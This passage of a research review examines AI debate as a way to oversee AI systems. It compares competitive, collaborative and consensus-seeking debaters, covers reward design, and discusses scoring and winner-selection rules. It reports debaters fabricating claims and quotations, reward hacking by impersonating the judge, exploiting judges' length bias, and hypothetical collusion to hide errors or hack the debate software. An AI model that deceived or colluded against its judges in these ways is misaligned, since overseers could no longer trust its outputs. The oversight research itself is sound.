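*When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* comes closest to comparing debaters that share with debaters that argue hard. Pairs of models had to decide whether a GPT-4 response contained an error, and one of the two models also acted as the judge. The 420 responses came from three tasks: writing a mathematics problem to a specification, checking a claim against evidence, and judging whether a question has an answer. About 62 per cent of the responses contained an error.

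In the competitive form, each debater defended an assigned verdict and tried to convince the judge. In the consensus-seeking form, the debaters revised their answers towards agreement. In the collaborative form, each debater still defended a verdict, but was told to supply evidence its partner had missed, accept valid points, quote the material exactly and name a possible weakness in its own case.

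The study's main measure is F2 = 5pr/(4p + r). Here p (precision) is the share of reported errors that are real, and r (recall) is the share of real errors that the method reports. F2 gives more weight to recall. These are the averages over ten runs, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Debater and judge | Second debater | Collaborative | Consensus-seeking | Competitive | Better model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
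| GPT-4o-mini | Llama-3.1-70B | 83.5 | 82.1 | 62.1 | 81.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | GPT-4o-mini | 83.1 | 82.4 | 71.0 | 81.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Mistral Small | 79.4 | 76.9 | 42.9 | 81.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Mistral Small | 79.8 | 77.2 | 60.8 | 77.3 |

If the collaborative and competitive scores in the first row stand in for Young's R and P, λ* would be about 21 points, while Δ, the gain over the better model alone, is only 2.6 points. The two differ here, although Young treats them as equal, because competition pushed the score far below what one model achieves without debate. In the third row, even the collaborative pair did worse than GPT-4o-mini alone.

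F2 favors judges that report errors readily. A judge that called every response wrong would catch every error and score about 89, more than any method in the table. Competition appears less harmful when measured by the F1 score, which weighs precision and recall equally. In a single run without random sampling, GPT-4o-mini as judge scored 76.3 after collaborative debate with Llama and 60.1 after competitive debate. With Llama as judge, the scores were 76.1 and 73.4, a much smaller drop.

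The competitive protocol was also at a disadvantage because it required a debate on every response, while the collaborative one skipped the debate if both models gave the same verdict at the start. One competitive debater therefore sometimes had to deny an error that both had seen. Adding the skip rule to competitive debate raised its scores, but they stayed below the collaborative scores for every pair.

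Scores depended more on the choice of judge in competitive debate than in collaborative debate. In the study's headline figures, swapping the judge changed the competitive score by 22.88 points and the collaborative score by 0.03. Over the ten runs in the table, the same swap changed the competitive score by 8.9 points and the collaborative score by less than half a point, so the headline figures probably exaggerate the difference. Competitive scores also fell as the number of rounds increased, while collaborative scores held steady.

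The transcripts suggest why. Competitive debaters misrepresented the task's requirements and pressed weak objections with overconfident phrases such as "fundamentally flawed". Consensus-seeking debaters mostly repeated each other. In debates where the two models initially disagreed, an independent rater found that competitive transcripts had the largest share of claims contradicted by the evidence. Young's model does not include this kind of fabrication, because a debater that argues hard in that model withholds knowledge but does not invent claims.

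One comparison is relevant to Young's claim that copies of a model have nothing to pool. Two copies of GPT-4o-mini debating collaboratively averaged 80.9, below the 82.2 that GPT-4o-mini scored alone in the same setting, while GPT-4o-mini paired with Llama scored 86.3. The gain seems to require two different models, but the comparison does not show whether any answer combined knowledge from both or one model corrected the other.

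These debaters received instructions but no rewards, so the experiment shows how these models respond when a prompt tells them to win but does not measure how large a reward for winning would make a model stop cooperating. GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 are also old models by late 2026.

### Why competition can leave a judge no wiser

The same paper explains the failure of competitive debate with the theory of *cheap talk*, which concerns messages that people can send at no loss to themselves. If the judge ignores everything the debaters say, neither debater gains by saying anything informative, and if neither says anything informative, the judge is right to ignore them. Economists call this a *babbling equilibrium*.

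Let E₀ be the lowest error rate the judge can achieve from the debaters' initial answers, before any debate. The paper measures competitive debate by

V = min over judging rules of max over equilibria of P(wrong verdict).

In words, the judge picks the best rule it can, knowing that the debaters will then settle into whichever equilibrium is worst for it. The judge can always ignore the debate, so V is at most E₀. Under any rule, a debater's payoff depends only on the verdict, and the verdict depends on what the debaters say, not on the truth. The debaters therefore have an equilibrium in which they say the same things whether or not the response contains an error. The debate then carries no information, so V is also at least E₀, and the two are equal.

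For collaborative and consensus-seeking debate, however, the paper uses the equilibrium that is *best* for the judge. It concludes that both are at least as good as competitive debate, but this conclusion rests on comparing their best cases with the worst case of competitive debate.

Competitive debate can have equilibria with very different error rates. Suppose the right verdict is "error" exactly when two fair coins match, and each debater has seen one coin. Debater A wants the verdict "error" and B wants "no error". If both report their coins truthfully and the judge compares the reports, the judge is always right. Neither debater can gain by lying, because the other's coin is equally likely to show either side, so the reports match half the time whatever the debater says. Honest reporting is therefore an equilibrium with an error rate of zero. Babbling, where the reports carry no information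 and the judge ignores them, is also an equilibrium, with an error rate of one half.

The example has compositional knowledge, since neither coin reveals anything without the other. But the honest equilibrium is fragile, because if B's coin came up heads 60 per cent of the time, A would do better to report heads whatever it had seen.

Consensus-seeking debate looks no better than competitive debate when judged by its worst equilibrium. Two debaters who care only about agreeing can always answer "error", which leaves the judge at E₀. Collaborative debate avoids this because the paper defines each debater's payoff as the information its message adds about the truth. Debaters with that payoff will inform the judge if they can, but this follows almost directly from the definition, and a designer could not give this reward without already knowing the truth.

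The pessimism about competition is fully justified in one case, when both debaters know the right verdict and can make any claim, true or false. They then face the same zero-sum game whether or not there is an error. The verdict "error" is equally likely either way, so the judge learns nothing even in the best equilibrium.

Defenders of debate would reply that some claims survive checking better than others. A debater can produce a genuine quotation or a working counterexample only if one exists. Irving and colleagues based their proposal on the premise that lies are harder to defend than to refute, and the cheap-talk model leaves out that difference. The paper acknowledges that its result is compatible with earlier experiments in which competitive debate informed the judge.

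The theory also predicts a milder failure than the one in the experiment. A judge that reasons perfectly can always ignore a bad debate and do as well as it would without one. The judges in the experiment scored up to 38 points below the better model alone, so competitive debaters must have misled them, which babbling does not explain.

### Letting debaters change sides

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, tested a form of collaboration in which debaters may concede. They selected 620 difficult multiple-choice questions on which two strong models disagreed and one was right. In the standard debate, each model defended its first answer for five turns. In *disagreement resolution*, each model looked for the main point of disagreement and then either kept its answer or adopted the other's. The discussion ended when the models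 agreed or after five turns. A much weaker model then gave the final answer.

| Method | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge without help | 19.2% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| Standard debate | 52.2% | 46.3% | 49.2% |
| Two independent advisers | 59.3% | 54.6% | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 56.5% | 67.6% | 62.1% |
| Stronger debater alone | 64.4% | 64.9% | 64.6% |

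Disagreement resolution beat debate in 10 of 12 combinations of debaters, judge and dataset, and in 8 of them the difference was statistically clear. With standard debate, these judges chose between the two debaters' answers no better than a coin toss, which would have been right half the time. But on average, disagreement resolution was slightly less accurate than the stronger debater alone, so a designer who knew which model was stronger could have used its answers without any discussion.

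The judge had little effect on the result. The debaters agreed in at least 96 per cent of cases, and in the sample that Jiang and colleagues checked, the judge accepted the agreed answer 605 times out of 607. The method's accuracy therefore depends on whether the debaters persuade each other of the right answer. On the hardest dataset, GPT-4o and Claude often agreed on a wrong answer, and disagreement resolution was right about 38 per cent of the time, compared with about 57 per cent for independent advisers and 64 per cent for Claude alone.

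GPT-4o in particular was easily persuaded to change its answer. In 50 per cent of its decisions it switched from a wrong answer to the right one, and in 36 per cent it switched from the right answer to a wrong one. By contrast, the models in Qian's debates on political questions nearly always kept their first answer. Language models therefore do not seem generally reluctant to change their answers, and their willingness to concede may depend heavily on the task and the instructions.

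With more capable judges, standard debate instead did better by about three points. Jiang and colleagues suggest that such judges can extract useful information from the conflict itself. The researchers assume that the debaters generally follow instructions and reason in good faith.

Knowledge was one-sided in this experiment because one debater began with the right answer. The results support the idea that a debater who must defend a fixed position can keep a judge from reaching an answer that one side already has. They don't show what happens when each side has half of the answer, which is the case Young's argument depends on.

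### When a reward replaces the instruction

The experiments described so far changed what debaters were supposed to do, but Young's argument is about what they gain. The best evidence in favor of competition comes from *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), in which Kenton, Janzer and colleagues trained debaters with a reward. They wanted to reduce *reward hacking*, in which a model learns to get high marks from its judge without doing the task well.

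For each mathematics problem, a debater called Alice wrote a solution and another called Bob criticized it. A weaker judge, which stayed fixed during training, read both and voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was right. Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favor, and Bob's was the remaining share. The same Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model played both roles and learned from both. For comparison, the Google DeepMind researchers trained Alice without Bob, using the same judge, and ran a third version that rewarded Alice for matching the true answer.

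Alice's accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6 per cent without Bob, 74.7 per cent with him and 77.3 per cent with the true answers, so Bob closed about 45 per cent of the gap. The results after the peak are more useful, because a designer without the true answers would not know when to stop training. Without Bob, accuracy fell while the judge's marks kept rising. Alice learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or a critic, and about 90 per cent of her solutions contained them by the time training was 30 per cent complete. With Bob, accuracy stayed near its peak.

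Alice and Bob were the same model, so Young's Δ would be zero. Competition helped anyway, because Bob's job was to make the judge harder to fool. In a blog post also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain that they keep only Alice's first answer after training. They compare Bob to a motivated defense attorney and accept that he may lie, provided that Alice's answers improve. The result is good evidence against a general claim that competition makes debate useless. It is not evidence against Young's compositional case, because there is no joint answer here for competition to destroy.

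The training results also cast doubt on how much we can learn about trained debaters from the instruction-only experiments. One prompt told Bob to be an "Honest Broker" who confirms correct solutions, and another told him to make the best case against Alice. Under both prompts, he often conceded early in training and rarely did by the end. When a prompt told Alice to give wrong answers, she learned to ignore it during training and reached about the same peak accuracy as she had without it.

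This supports Young's assumption that incentives shape what debaters do. A collaborative prompt might therefore lose its effect if training rewarded the winner. However, the experiment tested only one division of the reward and did not vary its size to find where Bob stopped conceding.

In early trials without a word limit, Bob wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate by exploiting the judge's preference for length. Limits of up to 150 words stopped this, but they may also keep him from explaining subtle errors. Even with the limit, he used capital letters and insisted that minor flaws were catastrophic. Brown-Cohen and Kenton attribute part of Bob's advantage to speaking second, since he can adapt his critique to Alice's solution.

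When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge further, Bob routinely invented quotations. Giving Alice a rebuttal raised this judge's accuracy, although she too resorted to bold type and accusations. Early trials with the standard judge showed no benefit from the extra turn.

In another test, Bob earned a reward for convincing the judge of the true verdict, whether or not it favored Alice. He could learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones when that was his only task, but he learned to convince the judge of the truth very slowly. A designer who rewards debaters for informing a judge, as the theory of collaborative debate assumes, might face the same difficulty even when the true answers are available.

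### Training that did not settle

In *When Debate Fails*, a study from an AAAI symposium, Guan and Hou (2026) trained debaters under the prover–estimator protocol that Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed. A *prover* defends an answer to a question about a long text by breaking it into smaller claims, and an *estimator* gives the probability that each claim is true. The prover then picks a claim whose probability it disputes, and they repeat the process until the claims are simple enough to check. A stronger language model then checks them.

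The estimator's penalty was the squared difference between its probability and the truth, counted as 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. The prover received more reward for exposing bad estimates and for reaching correct answers. Guan and Hou began with models of one billion parameters and also tried versions with three and eight billion.

Neither debater learned much. The smallest estimator's accuracy stayed around 0.6 without a clear trend, and in a sample debate the three-billion-parameter estimator gave probabilities near 0.5 at every level. The prover's reward stayed mostly negative or close to zero. The prover's smaller claims often had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support.

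Guan and Hou conclude in their abstract that the agents they trained either exploited the estimator's weaknesses or collapsed into "non-informative equilibria". Their measurements support only a weaker conclusion. By a standard measure, the smallest prover barely changed during training, so it may not have learned to play the game, and its behavior need not be an equilibrium. To show an equilibrium, the researchers would have to train each debater against a fixed opponent and find that it could not do better.

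Guan and Hou say that their results do not refute the protocol. They call the failures structural rather than a product of scale, but they also list small models, limited computing power and shallow debates as likely causes. Their largest model ran for only 120 training steps. The study is a reasonable warning that a game can have good equilibria that training does not find, a possibility that Young also acknowledges. It provides little evidence about whether larger models would find such equilibria.

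### How much one critique can do

Debate may help even without an extended contest. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tested a setup in which a critic could agree or disagree with a proposed solution and neither side received a reward. It compared this with *consultancy*, in which the proposer defends its solution to the judge and nobody criticizes it. The paper measured results with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognizing right and wrong solutions.

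| Debater | Judge | Gain from debate over consultancy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 |

The third gain fell to 7.3 points with a simpler judge prompt, partly because consultancy had done unusually badly with the original prompt. For the three pairs that benefited, the judge's verdict after the critic's opening message matched its verdict after the whole debate in 94 to 99 per cent of cases. Most of the improvement came from rejecting wrong solutions. Replacing the critic with a second consultant did not produce the same gain in the programming tasks, so the benefit did not come just from giving the judge more to read.

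Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, give an example of a critic correcting a judge's mistake. A program had to construct a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to s. The proposer's program rejected s only if it was below n, but the true minimum is 2n − 1. Without the critic, the judge tested the examples supplied with the problem and accepted the program. The critic pointed out the correct minimum and gave the case n = 3, s = 3, where the smallest possible sum is 5. The judge worked through this case and changed its verdict.

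The cheap-talk model excludes messages like this counterexample, which the critic could not have produced if the program had been correct. But the judge has to check it. In another case, a critic correctly warned that a program failed when n was 0. The judge wrote in a table that the program handled this case separately, which it did not, and dismissed the warning. For the gpt-oss pair, the judge did its own checking in 82 per cent of correct verdicts under consultancy and 31 per cent under debate.

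The critic and proposer were copies of one model, and the critic checked the proposer's answer rather than supplying a missing half of it. One message may be enough for such a check. Combining knowledge split between two models might take more exchanges, and Elasky and colleagues note that later messages could also be useful in training even if they do not change verdicts afterwards.

### Human judges and weaker AI judges

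Young's judge scores every answer perfectly, but real judges start with beliefs that a debate may not correct. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* tested whether debate corrects them, using 507 people and several language models as judges. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 defended a true statement about a scientific or technological development, such as supersonic aircraft, and another copy defended a false one. They spoke simultaneously, three times each. Before and after the debate, the judges chose which statement they thought was true.

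| Judge | Correct before debate | Correct after debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The changes for people, GPT-5.2 and Gemma-3-4B were statistically significant. Among people who instead questioned a single adviser, who might be defending either statement, accuracy fell from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent. Debate therefore seems to help people more than one-sided advice does, but the evidence is weaker than the 16-point gain suggests. The people who saw a debate started 10 points lower than those who questioned an adviser. Because that was below 50 per cent, guessing again would also have raised their accuracy on average. They finished only 9 points above the adviser group, a difference that chance could produce in groups of fewer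 than a hundred.

Groups of people in the study also voted after the debate, with confident voters' votes counting for more. The groups' accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent. Groups of language models did not improve significantly in the same way.

The paper's title overstates the contrast between people and models. The researchers recruited people so that about half began with a false belief about the topic, while most of the models already knew most of the answers. When a prompt gave the models a true or false belief, their accuracy also started near 50 per cent. After debate, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 50.3 to 60.1 per cent and GPT-4o's from 53.8 to 60.9 per cent, both significant gains, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell slightly. Whether debate helps an AI judge therefore depends heavily on the model, and it would be risky to assume that any particular judge would recognize a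 good joint answer.

### The test that is still missing

The six experiments cover different parts of Young's argument. The only one that trained capable debaters with a competitive reward used two copies of the same model.

| Experiment | What the researchers changed | Whether the debaters were different models | Closest part of Young's argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* | Instructions and protocol | In most pairs | Competition reduces the value of combining models |
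| Jiang and colleagues | Instructions and freedom to concede | Yes | Competition can hide knowledge that one side has |
| Kenton and colleagues | Presence of a rewarded critic | No | Rewards determine behavior |
| Guan and Hou | Training against no training | No, at the start | Training reaches equilibrium |
| *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* | Presence and length of criticism | No | The judge recognizes a better answer |
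| *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* | Judge and form of advice | No | The judge recognizes a better answer |

A direct test could use tasks like the evacuation problem of Li and colleagues, in which each agent holds a fact that the others need. Researchers would train pairs of debaters with a reward equal to the joint answer's score plus a bonus for arguing hard, vary the size of the bonus across training runs, and record whether each debater disclosed its fact.

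The researchers would first have to train the debaters to share facts without a bonus. Li and colleagues' agents usually failed to pool their facts even though they had no reason to withhold them. If the debaters share that badly from the start, raising the bonus might hardly change the score, and the researchers might wrongly conclude that the bonus does no harm.

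## Design choices that reduce the temptation, and their price

Young suggests that debaters with compositional knowledge may need weaker adversarial incentives than a designer would choose for oversight, or a cooperative arrangement instead of a debate. The payoffs in the two-action game show how a designer could weaken the incentives, but not what the designer would give up, since the debaters in that game never lie and have no errors to find in each other's answers.

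### Four ways to restore sharing

In the running example, a bonus of 5 stops the debaters from sharing because the first mover gets 11 if both argue hard and 10 if both share. The designer has to remove that 1-point difference and can do so in several ways with these payoffs. A bonus of 9 is harder to offset.

| Change | Both debaters share if | Change needed at a bonus of 5 | Change needed at a bonus of 9 |
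|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the bonus by x | λ − x < R − P | more than 1 | more than 5 |
| Fine a debater x for arguing hard | λ − x < R − P | more than 1 | more than 5 |
| Pay each debater x for a joint answer | λ < R − P + x | more than 1 | more than 5 |
| Take x from each debater if both argue hard | λ < R − P + x and λ < R − S | more than 1 | no amount works |

To a debater, a fine is the same as a smaller bonus. Giving the judge's score more weight has the same effect, since doubling the weight doubles the threshold from 4 to 8. Alternatively, the designer could take the bonus from the other debater instead of adding it to the total, which raises the threshold to 8 for evenly matched debaters.

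Rewarding joint answers can produce too many of them. On a question where forceful argument does better, with P at 11 and R at 10, a 2-point bonus for a joint answer raises each debater's score for sharing to 12, and the judge's score drops from 11 to 10.

The last change in the table makes the fallback less rewarding by applying a deduction to it. This fails at a bonus of 9 because the deduction does not apply when only one side argues hard, so the second mover can still get 11 by arguing hard after the first mover shares. A deduction above 13 would make the answer worse. The second mover would then rather share than argue hard against a first mover who argues hard, so the first mover would argue hard, get 11 and leave the judge with an answer worth 2.

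Punishing both debaters for a bad debate can also discourage criticism. *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, an essay by Abram Demski, quotes Vojtěch Kovařík's example of a debater who notices a fatal flaw that is hard to explain. Pointing it out would raise the chance of winning by 5 per cent but create a 10 per cent chance of confusing the judge. Suppose the debater would otherwise win half the time, and would win 55 per cent of the debates that leave the judge unconfused. If confusion leads to a draw, worth half a win, mentioning the flaw raises the debater's expected result from 0.5 to 0.545 wins, but if both debaters lose when the judge is confused, it lowers the result to 0.495, so the debater keeps quiet.

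### Different bonuses for the two speakers

The designer need not treat the speakers alike. Let λ₁ be the first mover's bonus and λ₂ the second mover's. The second mover reciprocates if R is above S + λ₂, and the first mover, expecting this, shares if R is above P + λ₁. Sharing therefore survives if

λ₁ < R − P and λ₂ < R − S.

In the example, the limits are 4 for the first mover and 8 for the second. Bonuses of 3 and 7 preserve the joint answer, but bonuses of 5 and 5 do not, although both pairs add up to 10. Giving 7 to the first mover and 3 to the second also loses the joint answer, because the first mover then gets 13 by arguing hard.

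The same conditions apply if the models became competitive during earlier training. A designer with one mildly competitive model and one strongly competitive model should let the strongly competitive one speak second. Its partner's opening contribution then gives it something to lose, whereas a competitive first mover can secure its preferred outcome before its partner speaks.

This arrangement leaves less room for error. With a bonus of 7, the second mover gets 10 by reciprocating and 9 by arguing hard, so a small mistake is enough to change its reply. Under the logit choice rule with β = 1, the first mover should allow for such mistakes as follows:

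| Second mover's bonus | Chance that it reciprocates | Largest bonus at which the first mover prefers to share |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 99% | 3.9 |
| 5 | 95% | 3.6 |
| 6 | 88% | 3.0 |
| 7 | 73% | 1.8 |

Bonuses of 3 and 7 would thus fail for debaters who make errors at this rate, while 3 and 5 would still work. The designer gains something from unequal bonuses, but should keep the second mover's bonus well below its theoretical limit.

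### The risk of collusion

Weakening the competition is risky because competition also protects the judge. Irving and colleagues warned that debaters with a joint reward could agree on consistent lies. Kovařík and Carey describe the bargain as "I won't tell on you if you don't tell on me". They expect it if, for example, both debaters earn a reward whenever both answers seem good.

In a zero-sum game, such a bargain cannot benefit both sides. Irving and colleagues point out that this remains true even if the debaters remember earlier debates, since they can do no better than treat each debate separately. With a shared reward, a bargain can benefit both, and repetition can help the debaters keep it, whether they have promised to share what they know or to hide each other's errors.

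The same concern applies to attacks on the debate itself. Irving and colleagues consider a debater that hacks the software so that both sides win forever, and they hope its opponent would win by reporting the attempt. An opponent has less reason to report it if its reward already depends mostly on the pair's joint success.

Young's debaters have no errors to hide, so a bonus of zero looks ideal in that game. The drawback of a weak bonus appears only when we add errors that a debater can expose.

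### The range of workable bonuses

Suppose that on some questions the debaters could combine their knowledge, while on others one debater's answer contains a hidden flaw that the other could expose. Exposing it costs the other debater c points and earns it the bonus λ. The designer can't tell the two kinds of question apart beforehand, so the same bonus applies to both. Debaters expose flaws only if λ is above c, and they share knowledge only if λ is below R − P. A workable bonus therefore has to satisfy

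c < λ < R − P.

If c is 1.5 in the running example, any bonus between 1.5 and 4 works. If c is 5, no bonus works. A bonus of 3 produces joint answers with hidden flaws, and a bonus of 6 exposes the flaws but produces no joint answers.

The loss c can easily be large, because it includes lost reward as well as effort. Both debaters receive the judge's score, and a judge who has not noticed a flaw will score the answer too highly. If a flawed answer looks worth 10 but is actually worth 6, the debater that exposes the flaw loses 4 points of its own reward. That loss already uses up the whole range for the bonus, so any effort on top of it leaves no workable bonus.

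Audits would help. If auditors would later find the flaw anyway with probability a, and would correct the score, silence protects the debater's 4 points only with probability 1 − a. With an effort worth 1 point, the cost is

c = 1 + 4(1 − a).

| Chance that an audit finds the flaw | Cost c | Workable bonus for both speakers | Workable bonus for the second mover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 | none | 5 to 8 |
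| 50% | 3 | 3 to 4 | 3 to 8 |
| 75% | 2 | 2 to 4 | 2 to 8 |

The last column suggests another use for unequal bonuses. Even without audits, a designer could give the first mover 3 points and the second mover 6. The second mover would then share on questions that reward sharing and expose flaws in the first mover's contribution on the others. But nobody would check the second mover. Giving the first mover another turn would not solve this, because its 3-point bonus would not make up for what it loses by speaking up.

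These calculations assume that forceful argument and fault-finding earn the same bonus. The conflict between the two limits would disappear if the designer could reward exposing real flaws without rewarding forceful argument in general. The judge would then have to distinguish real flaws from ones the debaters invented, which is difficult.

### Paying for refutations

Demski proposes a scoring system of this kind. One debater makes a proposal, and the two then take turns until neither has more to say or the debate stops at random. After each turn, the judge decides whether the new statement defeats the previous one, assuming that nobody will defeat the new statement. A debater earns 1 point for a convincing refutation, and its opponent loses 2. A debater who concedes loses no further points, and both debaters keep their scores from earlier exchanges.

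In Demski's example, someone finds a $100 bill and asks how to spend it. The first debater suggests buying a kitten. The second objects that the person may soon have to move to a flat that bans pets, and suggests bringing donuts to work instead. The judge is convinced, so the first debater loses 2 points and the second gains 1. The first replies that a friend would take the kitten and that the person's colleagues hardly eat donuts. This convinces the judge too, and the second debater concedes. Both finish on −1, because each refutation lowers their combined score by 1 point.

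The penalty exceeds the reward to make honest concession worthwhile. Suppose an honest refutation has just beaten a debater, which could concede or reply with a false argument that will fool the judge for one turn. Let p be the probability that the debate stops before the opponent can answer, and let L be the penalty for a refuted argument. If the opponent always refutes the lie when it gets the chance, lying is worth

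1 − (1 − p)L

compared with conceding. When L is 1, this equals p, so any chance of having the last word makes the lie profitable. When L is 2, it equals 2p − 1, which is negative as long as the debate is more likely to continue than to stop. With a stopping probability of 0.1, for instance, a lie gains 0.1 points under the smaller penalty and loses 0.8 under the larger one.

Honesty is then an equilibrium. A debater that opens honestly expects its opponent to concede, since any false objection would lose points. A debater that opens with a lie expects to lose 2 points. Because points accumulate, a debater that has lied once has no reason to keep defending the lie, whereas a losing debater in a winner-takes-all debate has nothing further to lose. Irving and colleagues had noticed the same problem and compared it to a Go player who starts a large fight when behind. They suggested letting the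 judge award graded scores that still add up to zero.

Demski's argument assumes that every bad argument, and every bad objection to a good argument, has a flaw that the debaters can find and explain to the judge. Even if this holds, dishonest equilibria may exist alongside the honest one. If debaters can always find a false refutation that fools the judge for a turn, a debater that exposes a lie risks losing 2 points to gain 1. It should expose the lie only if its refutation is at least twice as likely to succeed as a dishonest reply to it. Otherwise the first debater can lie, and the second will concede to avoid retaliation.

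A commenter on the essay raised this last possibility, and Demski accepted that the case for making the game non-zero-sum was weak. If lies always have convincing defenses, no scoring rule based on the judge's reactions can make honesty the only equilibrium, because honest and dishonest arguments receive the same scores. If those defenses eventually run out, an ordinary zero-sum debate already favors the honest side, provided it lasts long enough. The larger penalty helps only in a narrow range of cases in between, perhaps early in training, when debaters find honest refutations more easily than false ones.

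The scoring also permits the kind of bargain that Kovařík and Carey describe. Suppose that in each of a series of debates, both debaters make one false claim that the other could refute. If both stay silent, each gets 0. If one breaks the bargain, it gains 1 point once, and from then on both refute each other and each loses 1 point per debate. With a discount factor δ, silence is at least as good if

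0 ≥ 1 − δ / (1 − δ),

or δ ≥ 1/2. A penalty of 1 would make the game zero-sum, and mutual refutation would then cost each debater nothing on average, so the threat would not hold the bargain together at any discount factor below 1. The extra point of penalty that encourages a beaten debater to concede therefore also makes it possible for two liars to protect each other.

Demski argues that the general worry about collusion attributes too much human behavior to the training process. If training rewards each statement only for its immediate consequences, a debater in a prisoner's dilemma learns to defect. In this report's terms, δ is close to zero and the bargain fails. However, a designer could not easily check for collusion by reading transcripts. Debaters in the honest equilibrium also concede as soon as they can, so they get little practice at refuting lies.

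Demski sees another advantage in a game that both debaters can play honestly. If researchers could detect deliberate deception inside a model, they could penalize it without making the game unplayable for one side. Demski doubts that this would work in standard debate, where the second debater may need a plausible lie to compete with the best answer. But the original rules from Irving and colleagues allow both debaters to defend the same answer.

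Rewarding refutations does not by itself solve the compositional problem. In the unlicensed drug example, suppose the first debater explains the pharmacology and the second adds the law to produce a complete recommendation. If the judge treats the complete answer as defeating the incomplete one, the first debater loses 2 points for sharing. The judge would have to distinguish additions from refutations and reward them differently.

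### Committing to a rule for choosing the winner

A designer can also keep the competition and change how the judge picks a winner. Heckett and Conitzer (2025), in *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate*, study a judge who announces a rule in advance to two debaters that care only about winning. Their arguments are verifiable, so the facts limit what each can say. The judge wants the better-supported side to win but lacks the time to hear all the evidence.

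The main example is a politician who wants to know whether past minimum wage increases went along with higher or lower productivity. Two economists know the answer and want opposite policies. One has 32 supporting cases and the other has 8, but the politician can check only four from each. Both can easily supply four, so the politician learns nothing just from receiving them.

The politician can instead announce an arbitrary preference, such as for countries whose names have seven letters. The number of letters has no bearing on productivity, but the economist with more cases is more likely to have four that fit. An economist with 32 cases can choose from 35,960 different sets of four, compared with 70 for an economist with 8 cases. A good rule makes the economist with more sets to choose from more likely to win.

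How well this works depends on what the debaters know about each other. If each knows which arguments the other has, the politician can randomly highlight about 1 in 222 of all possible sets for each economist. A highlighted set beats one that isn't highlighted. For each pair of highlighted sets, the politician tosses a coin in advance to pick the winner. The economist with 32 cases will have about 162 highlighted sets on average, and the other will usually have none. If the weaker side has one, the stronger side almost certainly has a set that beats it. Heckett and Conitzer show that some rule of this type picks the right economist at least 99.99 per cent of the time. More generally, as the ratio of the two sides' options rises, the smallest possible error falls faster than one divided by any power of that ratio.

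Choosing the set that beats a particular opponent requires knowledge of the opponent's options. If these are private, the judge can publish a random ranking of every argument each side might make and declare the higher-ranked argument the winner. Each debater then simply plays its highest-ranked argument. The wrong side wins only if it happens to hold the highest-ranked argument available to either, so the probability of error is its share of all the available arguments:

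error = (wrong side's options) / (both sides' options).

For the two economists, this is 70/36,030, or about 0.2 per cent. If the right side has only ten times as many options, the error is 1/11, or about 9 per cent. Heckett and Conitzer prove that private information can make it impossible to get the error much lower. For any ratio r, they construct a debate in which every rule has an error of at least 1/(2r), which is 5 per cent when r is ten.

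With private information, extra evidence can even hurt the side that should win. Suppose the wrong side holds rock, paper or scissors, and the right side holds the one item that beats it. The usual rules of the game always pick the right side. If the right side instead holds all three items but doesn't know what its opponent holds, it can't reliably choose the winning one, and every possible rule has an error of at least 1/6.

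These results show that a judge can benefit from competition without following every argument, but they depend on strong assumptions. The side that should win must have more arguments available, and the judge must know in advance how likely each possible situation is. Finding the best rule may also be impractical. Even deciding whether an error-free rule exists is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case efficiently. In the minimum-wage example, a complete rule would be a table with about 65 million rows and 65 million columns.

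Taking turns also limits what the judge can reward. Heckett and Conitzer have the debaters act simultaneously, and note that the judge of a sequential debate sees only the second debater's actual reply. The judge therefore can't reward or punish the second debater for what it would have said after a different opening. In Young's game, those hypothetical replies determine whether the first mover can safely share.

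The rules also make one of two complete positions the winner. Debaters who care only about winning have no reason to build a joint answer, so a better rule for picking the winner does not help solve the compositional problem.

### Keeping the game zero-sum and changing the protocol

A designer could make flaws easier to find instead of increasing the reward for exposing them. In some debates, finding a flaw takes so much computation that no reward would help. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* gives the example of a debater who claims that a very large number is prime, although it is the product of two primes. The debater divides all the smaller numbers into ranges and claims that no range contains a factor. A quick test shows the opponent that the number isn't prime, but finding a factor could be infeasible for any computer. The opponent therefore knows that one of the claims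 is false but can't tell which. Researchers call this the *obfuscated arguments problem*.

Prover–estimator debate gives the two sides different jobs so that the honest side does not have to locate the flaw. It works as follows:

1. The *prover* answers a yes-or-no question, and the *estimator* gives the probability that the answer is yes.
2. The prover says whether this probability is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the question into smaller claims.
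3. The estimator gives probabilities for the smaller claims.
4. The protocol works out what those probabilities imply for the original question. If the result differs from the estimator's first figure in the direction the prover predicted, the prover gains points and the estimator loses the same number. If it differs in the other direction, the prover loses points to the estimator.
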